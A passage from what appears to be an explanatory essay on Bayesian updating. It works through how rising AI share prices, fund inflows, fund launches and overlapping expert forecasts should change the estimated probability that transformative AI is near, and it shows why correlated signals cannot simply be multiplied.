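| 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 30% | 39% | 34% |
| 60% | 69% | 65% |

The reader's starting probability affects the conclusion far more than the rise in share prices does. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo and someone who agrees with Erdil will still disagree widely after seeing the same rise. The starting probability also has to be one the reader held before the rise. If an expert became more optimistic partly because Nvidia's shares were soaring, adjusting that expert's forecast for the rise would count the same evidence twice.

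### Why three signals can be one

A reader who sees AI shares rise, money flow into AI funds and issuers launch dozens of new ones may feel that three kinds of evidence agree. If each were 1.22 times as likely when transformative AI is near as when it is not, and independent of the others, their combined ratio would be about 1.8, which would raise the probability that it is near from 30% to 44%. With the ratio of 1.5 for each, which leaves out the effect of hype, the probability would reach 59%.

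Multiplying is wrong here because rising prices, inflows and launches reinforce one another, as the evidence on funds showed. Once we know that shares have risen, inflows should raise the probability only if they are still more likely when transformative AI is near than when it isn't. If savers chase a large rise 80% of the time whether or not transformative AI is near, the ratio for the inflow is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, and the probability stays at 34%.

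Launches could even lower it. Suppose a wave of launches follows 90% of rises during a craze but only 45% of other rises. The chance of seeing both a rise and a wave is then

- 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 48% if transformative AI is near
- 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 42% if it is not

The ratio falls to 1.14 and the probability to 33%. The new funds make it more likely that a craze caused the rise, so the rise becomes weaker evidence.

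Expert forecasts can overlap in the same way. Patel interviewed Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil within a few weeks, and anyone who followed AI in 2026 saw the same results in mathematics. If several experts shorten their timelines after the same breakthrough, their changes mostly reflect the same piece of news.

A second signal deserves full weight only if enthusiasm for AI shares would not have produced it. Output per worker would probably meet this condition. If businesses that had adopted AI began to produce much more per worker than similar businesses that had not, and this were 1.5 times as likely when transformative AI is near as when it is not, the reader could multiply 1.5 by the 1.22 for the share rise. The probability would then go from 30% to 44%.
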